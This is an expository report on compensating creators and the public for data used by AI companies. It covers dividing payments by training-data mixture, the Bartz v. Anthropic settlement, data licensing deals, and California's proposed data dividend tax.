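A 1 percent increase in book tokens raises the model's performance by about 0.3 percent, and a 1 percent increase in web tokens raises it by about 0.7 percent. Paying each source for what its last token adds, multiplied by its number of tokens, gives books 30 percent of the money and web text 70 percent, whatever the mixture of the two.

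If a token costs the same from either source, the company does best when the last token from each adds the same value, which happens when books make up 30 percent of the mixture. The share of books in the mixture then matches their contribution, as Weyl and Castro Fernandez would expect, and the $600 million figure is correct.

Now suppose there are only enough books to fill 10 percent of the training run, so the company uses all of them and fills the rest with web text. Performance falls by about 14 percent, and one more token of books would add nearly four times as much as one more token of web text. Books still contribute 30 percent, but they make up only 10 percent of the mixture. Paying by mixture would therefore give their authors $200 million instead of $600 million, even though scarcity ought to raise the price of books.

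Unequal costs produce the same error. If finding and scanning books makes each book token three times as expensive, the company will choose a mixture with 12.5 percent books, even though the books' contribution hasn't changed.

| Invented case | Books in the mixture | Books' contribution | Payment by mixture | Payment by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of books, equal costs | 30% | 30% | $600 million | $600 million |
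| Book tokens cost three times as much | 12.5% | 30% | $250 million | $600 million |
| Only enough books for 10% | 10% | 30% | $200 million | $600 million |
| Only enough for 10%, but web text is a close substitute | 10% | 11% | $200 million | $218 million |

The last row uses a different formula, in which a token of books does the same job as a token of web text but 10 percent better. The mixture then prices books nearly correctly even though they are scarce, because the company can easily replace them. The size of the error for a scarce source depends on how replaceable that source is, which the mixture alone doesn't show.

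Companies can partly make up for scarcity by training on the same books more than once. Using them twice would bring books to 20 percent of the mixture and their payment to $400 million. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that a model trained on a blend of sources tolerates much more repetition than one trained on a single source, and that larger models get more out of limited data. But each repetition helps less than the last, so a company would normally stop while the mixture still understated the value of books.

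One way to fix the method is to pay according to the mixture the company would have chosen if every source were plentiful and equally cheap. In the example, this gives 30 percent. The company never faced that choice, so someone would have to predict it.

### How well researchers can predict the best mixture

The tool for this is a mixture law, a scaling law that includes the proportions of the data sources. Researchers fit one to many small training runs and use it to choose the proportions for a large one. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes two forms. In the simpler form, the mixture affects only the lowest error a model can reach, so the same mixture is best at every size. In the other, the best mixture changes with scale. Ma and Narayanan cite work by Shukor and colleagues in which fixed proportions did best. If that result holds, a source's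 percentage could stay the same from one model to the next. Otherwise, it would need to be recalculated for each model.

Small experiments can also mislead. If a source of 10 billion tokens makes up 10 percent of a 10-billion-token test run, the model reads a tenth of the source once. At 10 percent of a 15-trillion-token run, it would read the entire source 150 times. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies this kind of discrepancy as the reason mixture experiments fail to scale, and proposes a fix.

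The most damaging evidence comes from *Aioli* (Chen et al., 2024), which compared existing ways of choosing a data mixture with taking equal amounts from each group of data. It measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. No existing method consistently beat equal amounts, and some did up to 6.9 points worse. The paper found that each method assumed a relationship between mixture and error but set the numbers in it inaccurately. Its own method, which re-estimates the relationship during training, beat equal amounts on all six datasets, but by an average of only 0.27 points.

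That result is somewhat weaker evidence against mixture laws than it first seems, because the test averaged performance over the groups, which favours a method that treats them equally. A company that cares more about code than poetry would not want equal amounts. The laws have also improved. Ma and Narayanan say the older methods failed because they ignored interactions, such as the way training on code might improve a model's mathematics. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the error on one kind of text depends on the weights of all the others in a way that no simple formula captures. Its laws fit the results more closely than earlier ones and produced better mixtures.

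Better predictions may still not be good enough for setting payments, because mixtures that perform almost equally well can lead to very different payments. In the books-and-web formula, choosing 20 percent books instead of 30 lowers performance by less than 3 percent but takes $200 million away from authors. Engineers can reasonably ignore a small loss of performance when finding a better mixture would take many more experiments, so a company's actual mixture may reflect habit as much as anything it has learned about value.

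An alternative is to price whole sources with the small stand-in model from *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* and use a scaling law to estimate the gain for the full-size model. This avoids inferring value from the company's choices. The compared results agreed, but both came from the small model, so they don't confirm that the prices hold for a large one.

Whichever method people choose, the company has the evidence about data quality. He and colleagues assume that model producers can check data quality by running scaling experiments, while data owners have only a rough idea of it. In their model, the informed buyers do best by treating good and bad data alike, so owners of good data can't get a higher price for its quality.

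Disclosing the mixture and the test runs would remove some of that advantage. The division gives the company little reason to cheat, since it pays out the same $2 billion however the sources share it. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* similarly finds that dividing the creators' share by quality leaves the company's profit unchanged. A company that also supplied some of the data would be an exception, because giving its own material more weight would reduce the payment to everyone else. A company would have less reason to understate the total if a regulator set it than if the company calculated the 20 percent itself.

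### Whether a collective body could pay it out

Even if the money is divided correctly among sources, someone must collect it and pass it on. The obvious model is ASCAP, an American society that licenses songs for many songwriters and pays them according to how often their music is played. In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025), the law professor Matthew Sag argues that a similar "Large Language Model Rights Association" would fail.

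His first reason is that individual licences don't scale. One work adds almost nothing to a model trained on trillions of tokens, so a licence is worth negotiating only with the owner of a large collection, and there are too few such owners, with too little text. Sag calculates that *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3. The existing deals don't show that licensing works for training either, since several are mainly for reliable access to content that a system can look up. He also points out that Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts.

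A collective body would avoid millions of separate negotiations, but Sag thinks it would have no basis for dividing the money. A radio station knows which songs it played, but there is no reliable way to determine which works influenced a chatbot's answer. He expects such a body to pay the large owners that already have deals and almost nobody else, making it more like a tax, or the medieval sale of indulgences, than a licensing society.

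The best reply is that a collective body could pay by source without tracing anything a chatbot writes. A company knows roughly what it trained on, so the body could base payments on the mixture or a corrected version of it. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper for a European Commission consultation, accepts that even a well-functioning licensing market could not reach most of the content in training sets. It proposes a collective payment tied to the training of models, built on European copyright law and the rules for selling in the European market. Such a scheme would resemble a tax, as Sag says, but that counts against it only if its supporters claim to measure each author's influence. His point that one work adds almost nothing doesn't apply to all books together.

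Tracing is easier when an AI system looks things up while answering. *Compensation Design* (2026) describes how Parallel, a startup that builds a search engine for AI agents, now pays publishers and independent creators by estimated Shapley value when agents use their work. An answer that draws on five pages has only 32 possible combinations of sources to consider. Sag himself sees a plausible case for licensing this kind of use. But such a scheme pays nothing for the use of articles in training the model.

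Even with records of who used what, a payer must still choose how to divide the money, as in music streaming. *Compensation Design* distinguishes pro-rata payment, which divides all the money in proportion to total streams, from user-centric payment, which divides each subscriber's fee among the artists that subscriber plays. If one listener plays 90 songs by one band, another plays 10 songs by a second band, and each pays $10, the first rule gives the bands $18 and $2, and the second gives them $10 each. A body distributing payments for AI answers would face the same choice, with heavy commercial users in the place of the first listener.

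For training, the remaining difficulty is dividing the money within each source. In the example, suppose the model trained on Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, of which a tenth came from books of 100,000 tokens each. The $600 million would then be split among 15 million books, at $40 a book, or about $13 if the body pays by the uncorrected mixture. A flat fee per book would ignore quality. In the economic model of creators' payments, when two creators split the revenue equally, the one with the better work earns less for each unit of quality, and payment in proportion to quality removes that difference. But weighting by quality requires measuring individual works, which paying by source was meant to avoid.

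Book authors could be found. The administrator of the Bartz settlement gathered contact details from more than 170 publishers, the US Copyright Office and a commercial register of book numbers, according to the *Order on Final Approval* (2026). Web pages have no such register, and many forum posts carry only a pseudonym. If the web's $1.4 billion were spread over 13.5 trillion tokens, a 500-token post would earn about five cents, less than it would cost to find the writer.

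## Payments to creators for AI training

Most of the money that creators have received from AI companies comes from one lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued in 2024 over books that Anthropic had downloaded from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, two online collections of pirated copies. In June 2025 the judge, William Alsup, ruled that training a model on books was fair use if the company had acquired them legally. He rejected that defense for the pirated downloads and set that part of the case for trial in December. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case before the trial.

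Both sides had a lot to lose. American copyright law lets a court award between $200 and $150,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss, so damages for the 482,460 books in the case could have ranged from $96 million to $72 billion. If a jury had accepted the fair use defence, or a higher court had broken up the class, the authors would have received nothing. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over from Alsup, approved the settlement in July 2026. In her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), she noted that the settlement paid about $3,000 a book, four times the $750 most commonly awarded in copyright cases.

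### Which books qualified

Anthropic downloaded about 7 million files. According to the court-authorised *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, about 3 million were duplicates. That left roughly 4 million different works, 2.5 million of them in languages other than English.

A book qualified for payment only if it had a standard book number or Amazon's equivalent and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. Most of the foreign-language books and many of the English ones failed this test. The final list held about 12 percent of the 4 million works. If Anthropic had spread the same total across all 4 million, it would have paid about $375 for each.

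The test follows from the law, under which an owner who registers too late cannot claim damages in the range fixed by law and has to prove her losses from the piracy. Publishers often handle registration, so some authors lost their payment because a publisher neglected it. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* reports that Macmillan has offered to make up the loss to its own authors. Owners of books left off the list keep the right to sue.

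### What each book earns

Owners claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3 percent, compared with about 10 percent in a typical class action. Because the fund is fixed and nothing goes back to Anthropic, each additional claim reduces the payment for every other book. In March 2026, when owners had claimed 264,809 works, the Authors Guild estimated the payment at about $4,876 a work if nobody else filed a claim.

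The $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $3,405 for each claimed work. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation that legal, administrative and other costs take about $278 of that, leaving $3,127 plus interest. This net payment is slightly above the original estimate of $3,000 before fees because some owners never filed claims.

The lawyers first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded them $101.6 million, or 6.8 percent of the fund, after multiplying the $27.1 million value of their hours by 3.75. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) puts the award at about $2,953 an hour. The three class representatives asked for $50,000 each and received $15,000 each.

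An author whose publisher still holds the rights normally splits the payment equally with the publisher, so each gets about $1,560. Bloomsbury announced that 14,087 of its titles were on the list, and Writer Beware estimates Bloomsbury's half at about $21 million. Authors who publish their own books, or who have recovered their rights, keep the whole payment.

The settlement's administrator expected to send the first payments in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Verge, reports that Milan has confirmed receiving hers. The first instalment is $2,203.56 a work, about 70 percent of the expected total, and *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) estimates the remainder at about $930. Anthropic owes its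 last $450 million within 30 days of its stock market listing on 19 November, or by about 19 December. Owners who disagree about how to divide a payment will wait longer.

### Damages, not a share of profits

The settlement resolved a class action that Alsup had allowed authors to bring only over the piracy. Under his ruling, a company that bought a copy of each book and trained on it would have owed the authors nothing more. News reports nevertheless often describe the settlement as payment for training. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), for example, carried an Associated Press report that Anthropic had used the pirated copies to train Claude.

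Anthropic also stated in the settlement that it had not used either pirate collection to train any commercially released model. Because the case never went to trial, no court tested that statement. If it is true, owners are receiving $3,127 a book for copies that were not used to train the public versions of Claude.

The amount paid for each book in the Anthropic settlement does not depend on what the book contributed. A famous novel earns the same as a forgotten manual, and neither would earn more if Anthropic's profits rose. Only the timing of the payments depended on the company's finances. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), Anthropic had to pay the last two instalments early if it raised enough money from investors.

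Members of the class gave up their claims over past copying, including copying to train models, so part of the $1.5 billion settlement could count as payment for the training claims. That part is probably small, because Alsup had already ruled against the three named authors on training. Members kept their claims over what Anthropic's models produce and over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onward.

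A penalty can be much larger than a dividend. In the hypothetical example of a $10 billion model, a corrected payment to book authors came to $40 a book, about one-eightieth of the Bartz payment. The penalty is high to discourage piracy, and a company can avoid it next time by buying a copy. *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reports that some authors called the payment small compensation for a continuing threat. Others had asked the court to order a licensing scheme or to make Claude credit its sources, but Martínez-Olguín ruled that these requests went beyond the settlement.

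The case provides evidence on the cost of running a dividend for authors. The administrator, whose notices reached possible owners of 99.5 percent of the listed books, expected to spend about $15 million, or $34 for each claimed work. That is about 1 percent of a $3,127 payment, but it would take up most of a $40 one. Later payments would cost less to send because the administrator would already have the addresses.

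### Seventy-three data deals

Outside the courts, AI companies pay for data mainly through contracts with holders of large collections. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) compiles 73 deals that companies or journalists had made public. It lists each deal's type of material, buyer, price if known, and whether the seller had agreed to share the money with the people who made the material. Where a source gave a range of prices, it uses the lowest.

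News was the most common material, with 26 deals, followed by images with 16, academic work with 15 and posts by internet users with 14. OpenAI was the buyer in 24. Sixteen deals had a public price. Fifteen of these, worth $677.3 million together, involved no sharing with creators. Six of the 73 deals did provide for sharing, but only one of those had a public figure, which was $2,500. Publicly reported royalties therefore come to about 37 cents for every $100,000 in the 15 deals without sharing, which is why Jia and colleagues write that creators' royalties round to zero.

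The claim concerns documented payments, and documentation is sparse. Five of the six sharing deals could have paid substantial undisclosed sums. A newspaper may also share money with its journalists under its contracts with them without mentioning this when it announces a deal. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that 7 of their 24 deals paid creators, a much higher proportion than 6 in 73, although the two collections cover different deals. The $677.3 million is not a yearly income, because some contracts last for years. News Corp's, for instance, is worth roughly $250 million over five years.

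Reddit had taken in $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and shared none of it with its users.

Jia and colleagues give three reasons why money paid for training data stays with the collectors instead of reaching creators. Creators' names get lost as people copy data from one dataset to another, so nobody knows whom to pay. The paper cites an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70 percent lacked licence information. Creators also have to accept websites' standard terms, which often give the sites broad rights to reuse what they post. Finally, buyers usually pay a lump sum, so creators get nothing extra if the data turn out to be valuable.

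They call this pattern an "economic data processing inequality", after a theorem in information theory which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. In their analogy, the maker's share shrinks at each step from raw text to finished product. The analogy is loose because the theorem always holds, while a contract can pass a royalty down any number of steps, as music publishers have long done. They propose a market in which small experiments match datasets to the tasks they would improve, software logs where each record came from, and prices follow measured usefulness. Because methods of data valuation disagree, those prices would depend on the method used.

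Stock-photo libraries pass on some of their income from AI licences to contributors. Shutterstock set up a fund in 2022 to pay photographers and illustrators whose pictures went into AI training datasets, and in 2023 and 2024 it signed several licences with AI companies, each worth at least $10 million. The fund is closer to a data dividend than the Bartz payment, because it comes out of income from AI and can continue as long as the licences do. The sum per person depends on the size of the library. Suppose a fund passes on a fifth of a $10 million licence that covers 100 million pictures. Each picture earns two cents, and a photographer with 1,000 pictures gets $20. The library also sets the rate, so photographers have no more bargaining power than before.

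### When payment speeds up displacement

More generous revenue sharing would affect the market for creators' work as well as their income. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) model a platform whose AI learns from creators and competes with them. If the platform pays creators nothing, it has to protect their sales so that they keep working. If it must share its AI revenue with them, it no longer needs to protect those sales. The weaker creator then loses all her sales but earns more than before by supplying data. Total surplus, the sum of everyone's gains, rises, but consumers are worse off.

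An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how all of this can happen at once. A writer sells stories that readers value at $10 and cost her $4 a copy to produce. An AI trained on her work writes stories that readers value at $9 and cost almost nothing to produce. She will stop writing unless she makes at least $1 per reader, and the platform needs her new stories to keep its AI up to date.

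Readers will pay the creator up to $1 more than the AI's price. If the platform sets that price at $3, she can ask only $4, which just covers her costs, and she gives up. If the platform charges $4, the lowest price at which she carries on, she sells at $5 and all the readers buy from her.

Now a law gives her 40 percent of the AI's revenue, and the platform raises its price to $5. She could still win the readers back by selling at $6, making $2 per copy, but her share of the AI's revenue gives her the same $2 without writing anything to sell, so she doesn't compete for them.

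| Gain per reader | Platform pays nothing | Platform shares 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | $5 | $4 |
| Writer | $1 | $2 |
| Platform | $0 | $3 |
| Total | $6 | $9 |

Readers pay $5 either way, but they now get the story they like less. The total rises because the AI's story costs almost nothing to produce.

The outcome depends on the AI's work being a close and cheap substitute for the writer's, and on the platform needing her future work. A company that could manage with the text it already holds would have no reason to protect her sales, and a law that made it pay would simply raise her income. In the example, the platform also gains from sharing, so it would share voluntarily. Few AI companies have done so, which suggests that they depend less on any one writer's new work than the platform in the example does.

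The form of the payment also affects how much readers gain. If the writer received a flat $2 per reader whether or not she competed, she would undercut any AI price above $3. The platform would have to charge $3 to keep the readers, who would then gain $6 instead of $4. The platform would keep $1. A share of revenue harms readers in this example because the writer earns more when the AI's price is high, so she has less reason to undercut it.

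Total surplus also counts a dollar the same whoever receives it. In the example, the platform gains $3, the writer gains $1, and the reader loses $1. A policy meant to reduce inequality could not treat those dollars as equal, especially if there are many readers and the platform has few shareholders.

### Why stronger rights may not raise pay

Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026) find that strong property rights, which would require AI companies to get creators' permission before training on their work, would still leave creators underpaid and would penalise originality. They propose intermediaries to deal with AI companies on creators' behalf.

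Payment by marginal value can penalize originality, even though it ought to reward work that nobody else can supply. This is because original work often doesn't stay unique for long. Suppose a poet spends $6,000 worth of effort developing a new style, and two imitators spend $1,000 worth each learning it. An AI that can write in the style is worth $12,000 to a company, and it can learn the style from any one of the three.

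The poet and the two imitators each have an absolute right to refuse to sell. But the company needs only one of them, and the poems already exist, so each would rather sell for a few dollars than lose the sale to another. The price falls to almost nothing. All three lose what they spent, but the poet loses six times as much as an imitator. Her copyright does not help her, because it protects the words of her poems and not their style.

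This is only one way strong rights could fail, and it happens only when the works are close substitutes, their makers bargain separately, and the work is done before anyone sets a price. A newspaper with exclusive reporting, or a publisher with thousands of textbooks, is in a much better position than the poet. The finding is still discouraging for creators in the United States, because it concerns stronger rights than Alsup's ruling leaves them.

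An intermediary that represented all three writers could ask for up to $12,000, enough to cover the $8,000 they spent. If it divided the money equally, though, each would receive $4,000. The imitators would each profit by $3,000 and the poet would still lose $2,000, so people would still do better to imitate. To reward the poet, the intermediary would have to decide who was original, which is harder than measuring whose text improved a model. It would also have to represent everyone, because if one imitator stayed outside, the company could buy from him alone, just as a firm facing a data strike could buy from strikebreakers.

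### Who receives nothing

The payments made so far go to the owners of works, who are not always the people who made them. Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, owns about 400 of the listed books outright, so the law entitles it to the whole payment for them. Faisal, citing The Seattle Times, reports that the company has decided to pass its $1.2 million on to the writers; a different owner could have kept the money.

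Most people who supplied training data own nothing that an AI company has had to pay for, and data unions have paid them at most about a dollar a year. Owning a work did not guarantee payment either. Anthropic copied the 2.5 million foreign-language books in the pirate collections in the same way as the English ones, but most of them earned their authors nothing.

The administrator sent notices to 594,945 possible claimants. Even if all of them were Americans, they would be less than 0.2 percent of the population, so the distribution of the payments across the population has a Gini index above 99. This concentration would matter less if the recipients were poor. Many authors earn little from their books, but about half of the money for books still under contract goes to publishers, and an owner with thousands of titles receives thousands of payments.

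The $1.5 billion total is too small to matter much for the distribution of income. It is less than 0.01 percent of one year's American output, and would have come to less than $5 each if divided equally among all Americans.

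## California's data dividend and the tax designed for it

In his State of the State speech in February 2019, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed a data dividend for Californians. He said he had asked his team to develop it because "your data has value and it belongs to you". KQED's *Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Users to Profit From Online Data* reported that he did not indicate whether he meant a tax on technology companies, a refund to their customers or something else.

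Other groups had their own versions of the dividend. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that had helped pass the state's privacy act, was drafting a bill, according to *California's Governor Signals Potential Threat to Businesses' Use of Consumer Data*, a client alert from the law firm Akin Gump. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, wanted the dividend to be stronger privacy law instead of money.

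Eight days after the speech, Assembly Member Levine introduced the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 950* (2019), which would have required businesses to publish the average value to them of one consumer's data and update the figure every 90 days. A business that sold data would also have had to tell any consumer who asked what price it got for theirs. There was no established way to calculate the average value, and the bill would have set up a commission to advise on how to measure it.

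By May the governor's team was consulting data scientists, and Jaron Lanier was meeting lawmakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom wants companies collecting personal data to share the wealth with Californians* (2019). The talks covered a fund like Alaska's, payments to people who let firms sell their information, and a tax whose revenue the state would pass on to residents. State senator Henry Stern proposed a joint committee to study the question, and a Senate committee approved the proposal. His colleague Bob Hertzberg, who had co-written the privacy act, told Techwire that a scheme resembling airline miles would give richer people more money. He preferred a royalty that the state would hold in trust for residents, and expected the process to take a few years. The governor's office had no update.

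### What the data might be worth

Companies had internal estimates of what different users' data were worth to them, but no public agency could see those estimates, so outsiders had to work from published accounts. *Who Owns Americans' Personal Information?* (Shapiro and Aneja, 2019) was the most detailed outside estimate. Robert Shapiro, an economic consultant, explained the method in Washington Monthly.

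Shapiro and Aneja estimated the value of personal data from advertising revenue. In 2010 the online advertising industry began letting people opt out of targeted advertisements. Three economists later found that advertisements shown to people who had opted out earned 52 percent less than comparable targeted ones, and Shapiro and Aneja took this 52 percent as the share of targeted advertising revenue that came from personal data. Targeted advertising earned $108.6 billion in the United States in 2018, so by their estimate the data accounted for $56.5 billion, or $202 for each of the country's 279.7 million internet users.

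Shapiro proposed that companies and users split this money equally, which comes to $101 a person for 2018. Each company would write one cheque to the government, which would pay households according to how many internet users they had. He expected the value to reach $434 a user by 2022, half of which would give a family of four $868. He justified the payments with John Locke's view that people come to own things by mixing their labor with them. Locke's theory seems to call for paying each person for what they had made, but Shapiro settled for equal payments because separate cheques from every company would be far too inefficient.

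The 52 percent probably overstates what the data are worth. It measures what a company loses when one person opts out and advertisers can still target everyone else. If advertisers could target nobody, they would still want customers, so they would bid more for untargeted advertisements and the loss would be smaller. Shapiro also describes the $56.5 billion as profit after costs, but 52 percent is a share of revenue, from which the company must still pay for the engineers and computers that do the targeting. However, the estimate covers only advertising, so it leaves out whatever firms earn by using the data to set prices or train AI.

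Other estimates vary widely. In *Can You Put a Price on Your Personal Data?*, a New York Times newsletter, Condliffe (2019) reported a broader estimate from Shapiro of about $240, which included data brokers and other firms. Senator Mark Warner, who was sponsoring a federal disclosure bill with Senator Josh Hawley, suggested $5 a month. Condliffe worried that both sums sounded "insultingly small" and would underwhelm people. Quartz reported that Chris Hughes proposed a fund financed by a 5 percent tax on every company that uses consumer data, including banks and shops, which he thought would raise $100 billion a year.

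At the low end, ITIF's *Your Data Isn't Gold; It's Not Even Yours* (2022), from a think tank sceptical of technology regulation, described a scenario in which Google's parent company Alphabet gave up $34 billion for 2021. Half would go to websites and video makers and half to about 3 billion users worldwide. At the high end, the Web3 Foundation, which supports blockchain projects, put the value at about $6,560 a year for an American in 2026, counting attention, content and prompts to AI systems as well as personal information.

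| Estimate | What it divides | Sum per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF | $17 billion of Alphabet's earnings, among users worldwide | $5.60 |
| Senator Warner | Value of one person's data to technology firms | $60 |
| Shapiro and Aneja | Half of $56.5 billion in American advertising revenue | $101 |
| Chris Hughes | A 5% tax on firms that use consumer data | About $400 per adult |
| Web3 Foundation | Attention, content and prompts as well as personal data | About $6,560 |

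The largest estimate is more than a thousand times the smallest, though much of that gap comes from counting different things. A worldwide average, for example, includes billions of people whom advertisers pay little to reach. Among the estimates for American advertising, about $100 to $200 is a reasonable range. Payments of that size would do very little to reduce inequality. The half that Shapiro wanted to return equals 0.14 percent of American output. A levy of 0.14 percent on all incomes, paid out equally, would lower the Gini index from 39.1 to about 39.05.

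### The Working Group's tax

The California Data Dividends Working Group published its plan in August 2020, and it later appeared as *A Data Dividend that Works* from the Berggruen Institute, a think tank that promised to press the legislature to adopt the plan. Three of the plan's authors, Nicholas Vincent, Hanlin Li and Brent Hecht, had worked on the 2019 simulations of paying people by measured contribution, and they strongly advised against that method.

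The group wanted to tax data directly but could not find a unit to tax. An excise like the one on cigarettes works because one cigarette is much like another, but firms keep data in many formats, and a record that is useless for one purpose may be valuable for another. A charge each time a firm used a record would need tracking technology that does not exist, and the tracking might reveal secrets, such as how a bank detects fraud.

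So the group chose a stand-in, the number of Californians whose data a firm stores. Firms would be grouped into brackets by number of users, with the smallest exempt, and each bracket would have its own tax rate on revenue. The state would tax only California's share of that revenue, based on the firm's sales in the state and the proportion of its users who live there. If a firm had $10 billion in worldwide revenue and the state attributed 12 percent of that to California, the firm would pay tax on $1.2 billion, wherever it had its headquarters. The group chose to tax revenue rather than profit because many such firms put off making profits while they expand.

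The group also offered a simpler version, a flat tax on any firm that crosses a threshold, starting with the thresholds in the state's privacy act. That act applied to a business with more than $25 million in yearly revenue, data from 50,000 or more consumers, households or devices, or at least half its revenue from selling personal information. The group thought a flat tax would be harder on young firms. It admitted that drawing brackets was "more an art than a science" and that lobbyists would have time to get them changed.

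A separate flat tax would apply to every sale of personal data to third parties, with no exemption for small firms. Without this tax, a company could owe less by selling its records to a broker and storing fewer of them itself.

The plan sets no rates. The group supposed that a modest tax might add 10 percent to the $13.1 billion California expected from corporate tax in 2019, raising $1.31 billion, or about $33 per resident and $100 per household.

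Past a certain size, the brackets would also charge platforms less per user as they grew, even though the group meant to restrain the largest ones. The group wanted larger firms to pay a higher rate than smaller ones, but it also wanted the rate to fall with each new bracket so that firms would keep growing. Suppose the first million users are free, the next nine million cost a firm $1 each, and any beyond that cost 50 cents each. A firm with 10 million users would pay $9 million, or 90 cents a user, while a firm with 30 million would pay $19 million, or 63 cents a user.

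### Where the money would go

The group saw no point in sending cheques for $33 a person. It also noted that a tax on revenue brings in less during a recession, when people most need the money. It said legislators might then cut school funding to protect a popular payment, as it feared had happened in Alaska. It wanted to spend the money on education, public wifi and broadband, and baby bonds, which are savings accounts that the state would open for children at birth.

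The plan's own figures suggest that the money would not be enough for baby bonds. The plan cites an estimate by the economists Darrick Hamilton and William Darity that closing the racial wealth gap would take $50,000 to $60,000 for each newborn in the poorest quarter of families. At $50,000 each, $1.31 billion would cover about 26,000 babies a year. California had roughly 450,000 births a year at the time, so the money would reach fewer than a quarter of the babies in that group. Spending it on services would avoid sending out tiny cheques, but would not make the total any larger.

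The group replied that the tax was only one part of the dividend. It also wanted the state to create a Data Relations Board to do research, decide which firms counted as dependent on data, and recommend changes as the industry developed. It modeled the board on the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates air quality and funds research on it under a law that Congress has amended several times. The board would also run public data trusts, which would hold state and local government data and make it available to any qualified firm. Companies that contributed useful non-personal data would pay less tax, and the board would check each contribution to prevent credits for useless data.

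The plan also offers tax credits to firms that deal with data cooperatives. Each user who reached a platform through a cooperative could count for less in the firm's taxable total, or not at all. Data unions failed because they had nothing the platforms feared losing, but the credit would give firms a reason to pay cooperatives without the threat of a strike. If a firm owed $1 in tax for a user and the credit removed all of it, the firm would gain by paying a cooperative any amount under $1 to represent her, even if it already had all the data it wanted from her.

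Every dollar that moved from the tax to a cooperative would come out of the budget for schools. Firms would also have an incentive to set up compliant cooperatives that accepted a few cents. To prevent this, the group wanted the law to require cooperatives to stay independent of the companies they bargain with and to act in their members' interests.

### "Our data"

Newsom had said that data belong to the person they describe. The Working Group replaced "my data" with "our data". It argued that an AI system learns very little from one person and becomes useful by finding patterns across many people. The group compared this to a clothing factory, where each worker sews a single seam but only the finished shirt can be sold. Because one person's data have no price of their own, the group concluded, no individual has a claim to a particular sum, and the state should collect the money and spend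 it on things that everyone can use.

The comparison gives a good practical reason for a collective payment, because individual payments are hard to calculate when each person's contribution has no separate price. But it does not show that the data belong to the public, as the group wanted it to. A worker who sews one seam still gets her own wage, as does everyone else whose work is useless without other people's.

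The group also relied on its claim that data make the biggest platforms even bigger. It conceded in an appendix that studies disagreed on this and that more data bring diminishing returns on any single task. But it argued that a firm with a huge general store of data will have the right records when a new task comes along. That is plausible, but it supports giving competitors access to the data, as the data trusts would, more than it supports a tax.

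A better basis for "our data" is the data externality. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen developed a related idea in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), which distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the firm that collects her data from the horizontal relations between her and everyone who resembles her in some way. Firms make money mostly from the horizontal relations, because they use what they learn about some people to make decisions about others. Consent forms, rights to delete data and payments to individuals address only the vertical relation. In Kasy's example of the health insurer, the people who were refused cover had no dealings with the insurer when it collected the volunteers' records.

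On this view, everyone the data affect has a stake in how firms use them, including people who never signed up to anything. Public spending fits that better than cheques to contributors, since a free college place is open to the person the insurer turned away. But Viljoen's main conclusion is that democratic institutions should decide which kinds of data collection serve the public. Under a tax, the insurer can go on refusing people as long as it pays the tax. The Data Relations Board comes closer to what she wants, though the plan has it study and advise and gives it little power to forbid a use of data.

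### Selling privacy

Civil liberties groups objected to the version of the dividend in which companies pay people for their data. The EFF argued that privacy is a fundamental right guaranteed by California's constitution, and that payments would discourage people from exercising it. Only people with money could afford to refuse, which would divide the state into privacy "haves" and "have-nots". Everyone else would get a few dollars, and companies would keep collecting their data as before.

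Experimental evidence supports part of this. In *Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data*, Collis, Moehring and colleagues (2022) asked Americans for the lowest sum they would accept for a copy of everything in their Facebook accounts, including private messages. A computer then drew a random price, and the researchers bought the data at that price from participants who had asked for less. Participants had no reason to exaggerate because their answers affected whether they sold their data, but not the price they received.

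In a nationally representative sample, many people asked for less than $250 and many others for at least $10,000. People on low incomes asked for as little as half of what richer people did. Women asked for less than men and Black participants for less than white ones, even after the researchers allowed for income, education, Facebook use and beliefs about privacy. The researchers also recruited members of Andrew Yang's Data Dividend Project, who asked for more on average but showed similar gaps.

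The researchers then told participants either what Facebook earned from each North American profile or how much compensation some users had received after their data was misused. About 29 percent of the representative sample changed their figure, and 98 percent of those raised it. The gaps between groups narrowed but did not close. This supports the law professor Daniel Solove's warning that people cannot value their data accurately and may sell it too cheaply. Solove, in *Privacy as Property?*, adds that companies might feel entitled to use data more widely once they had clearly bought it.

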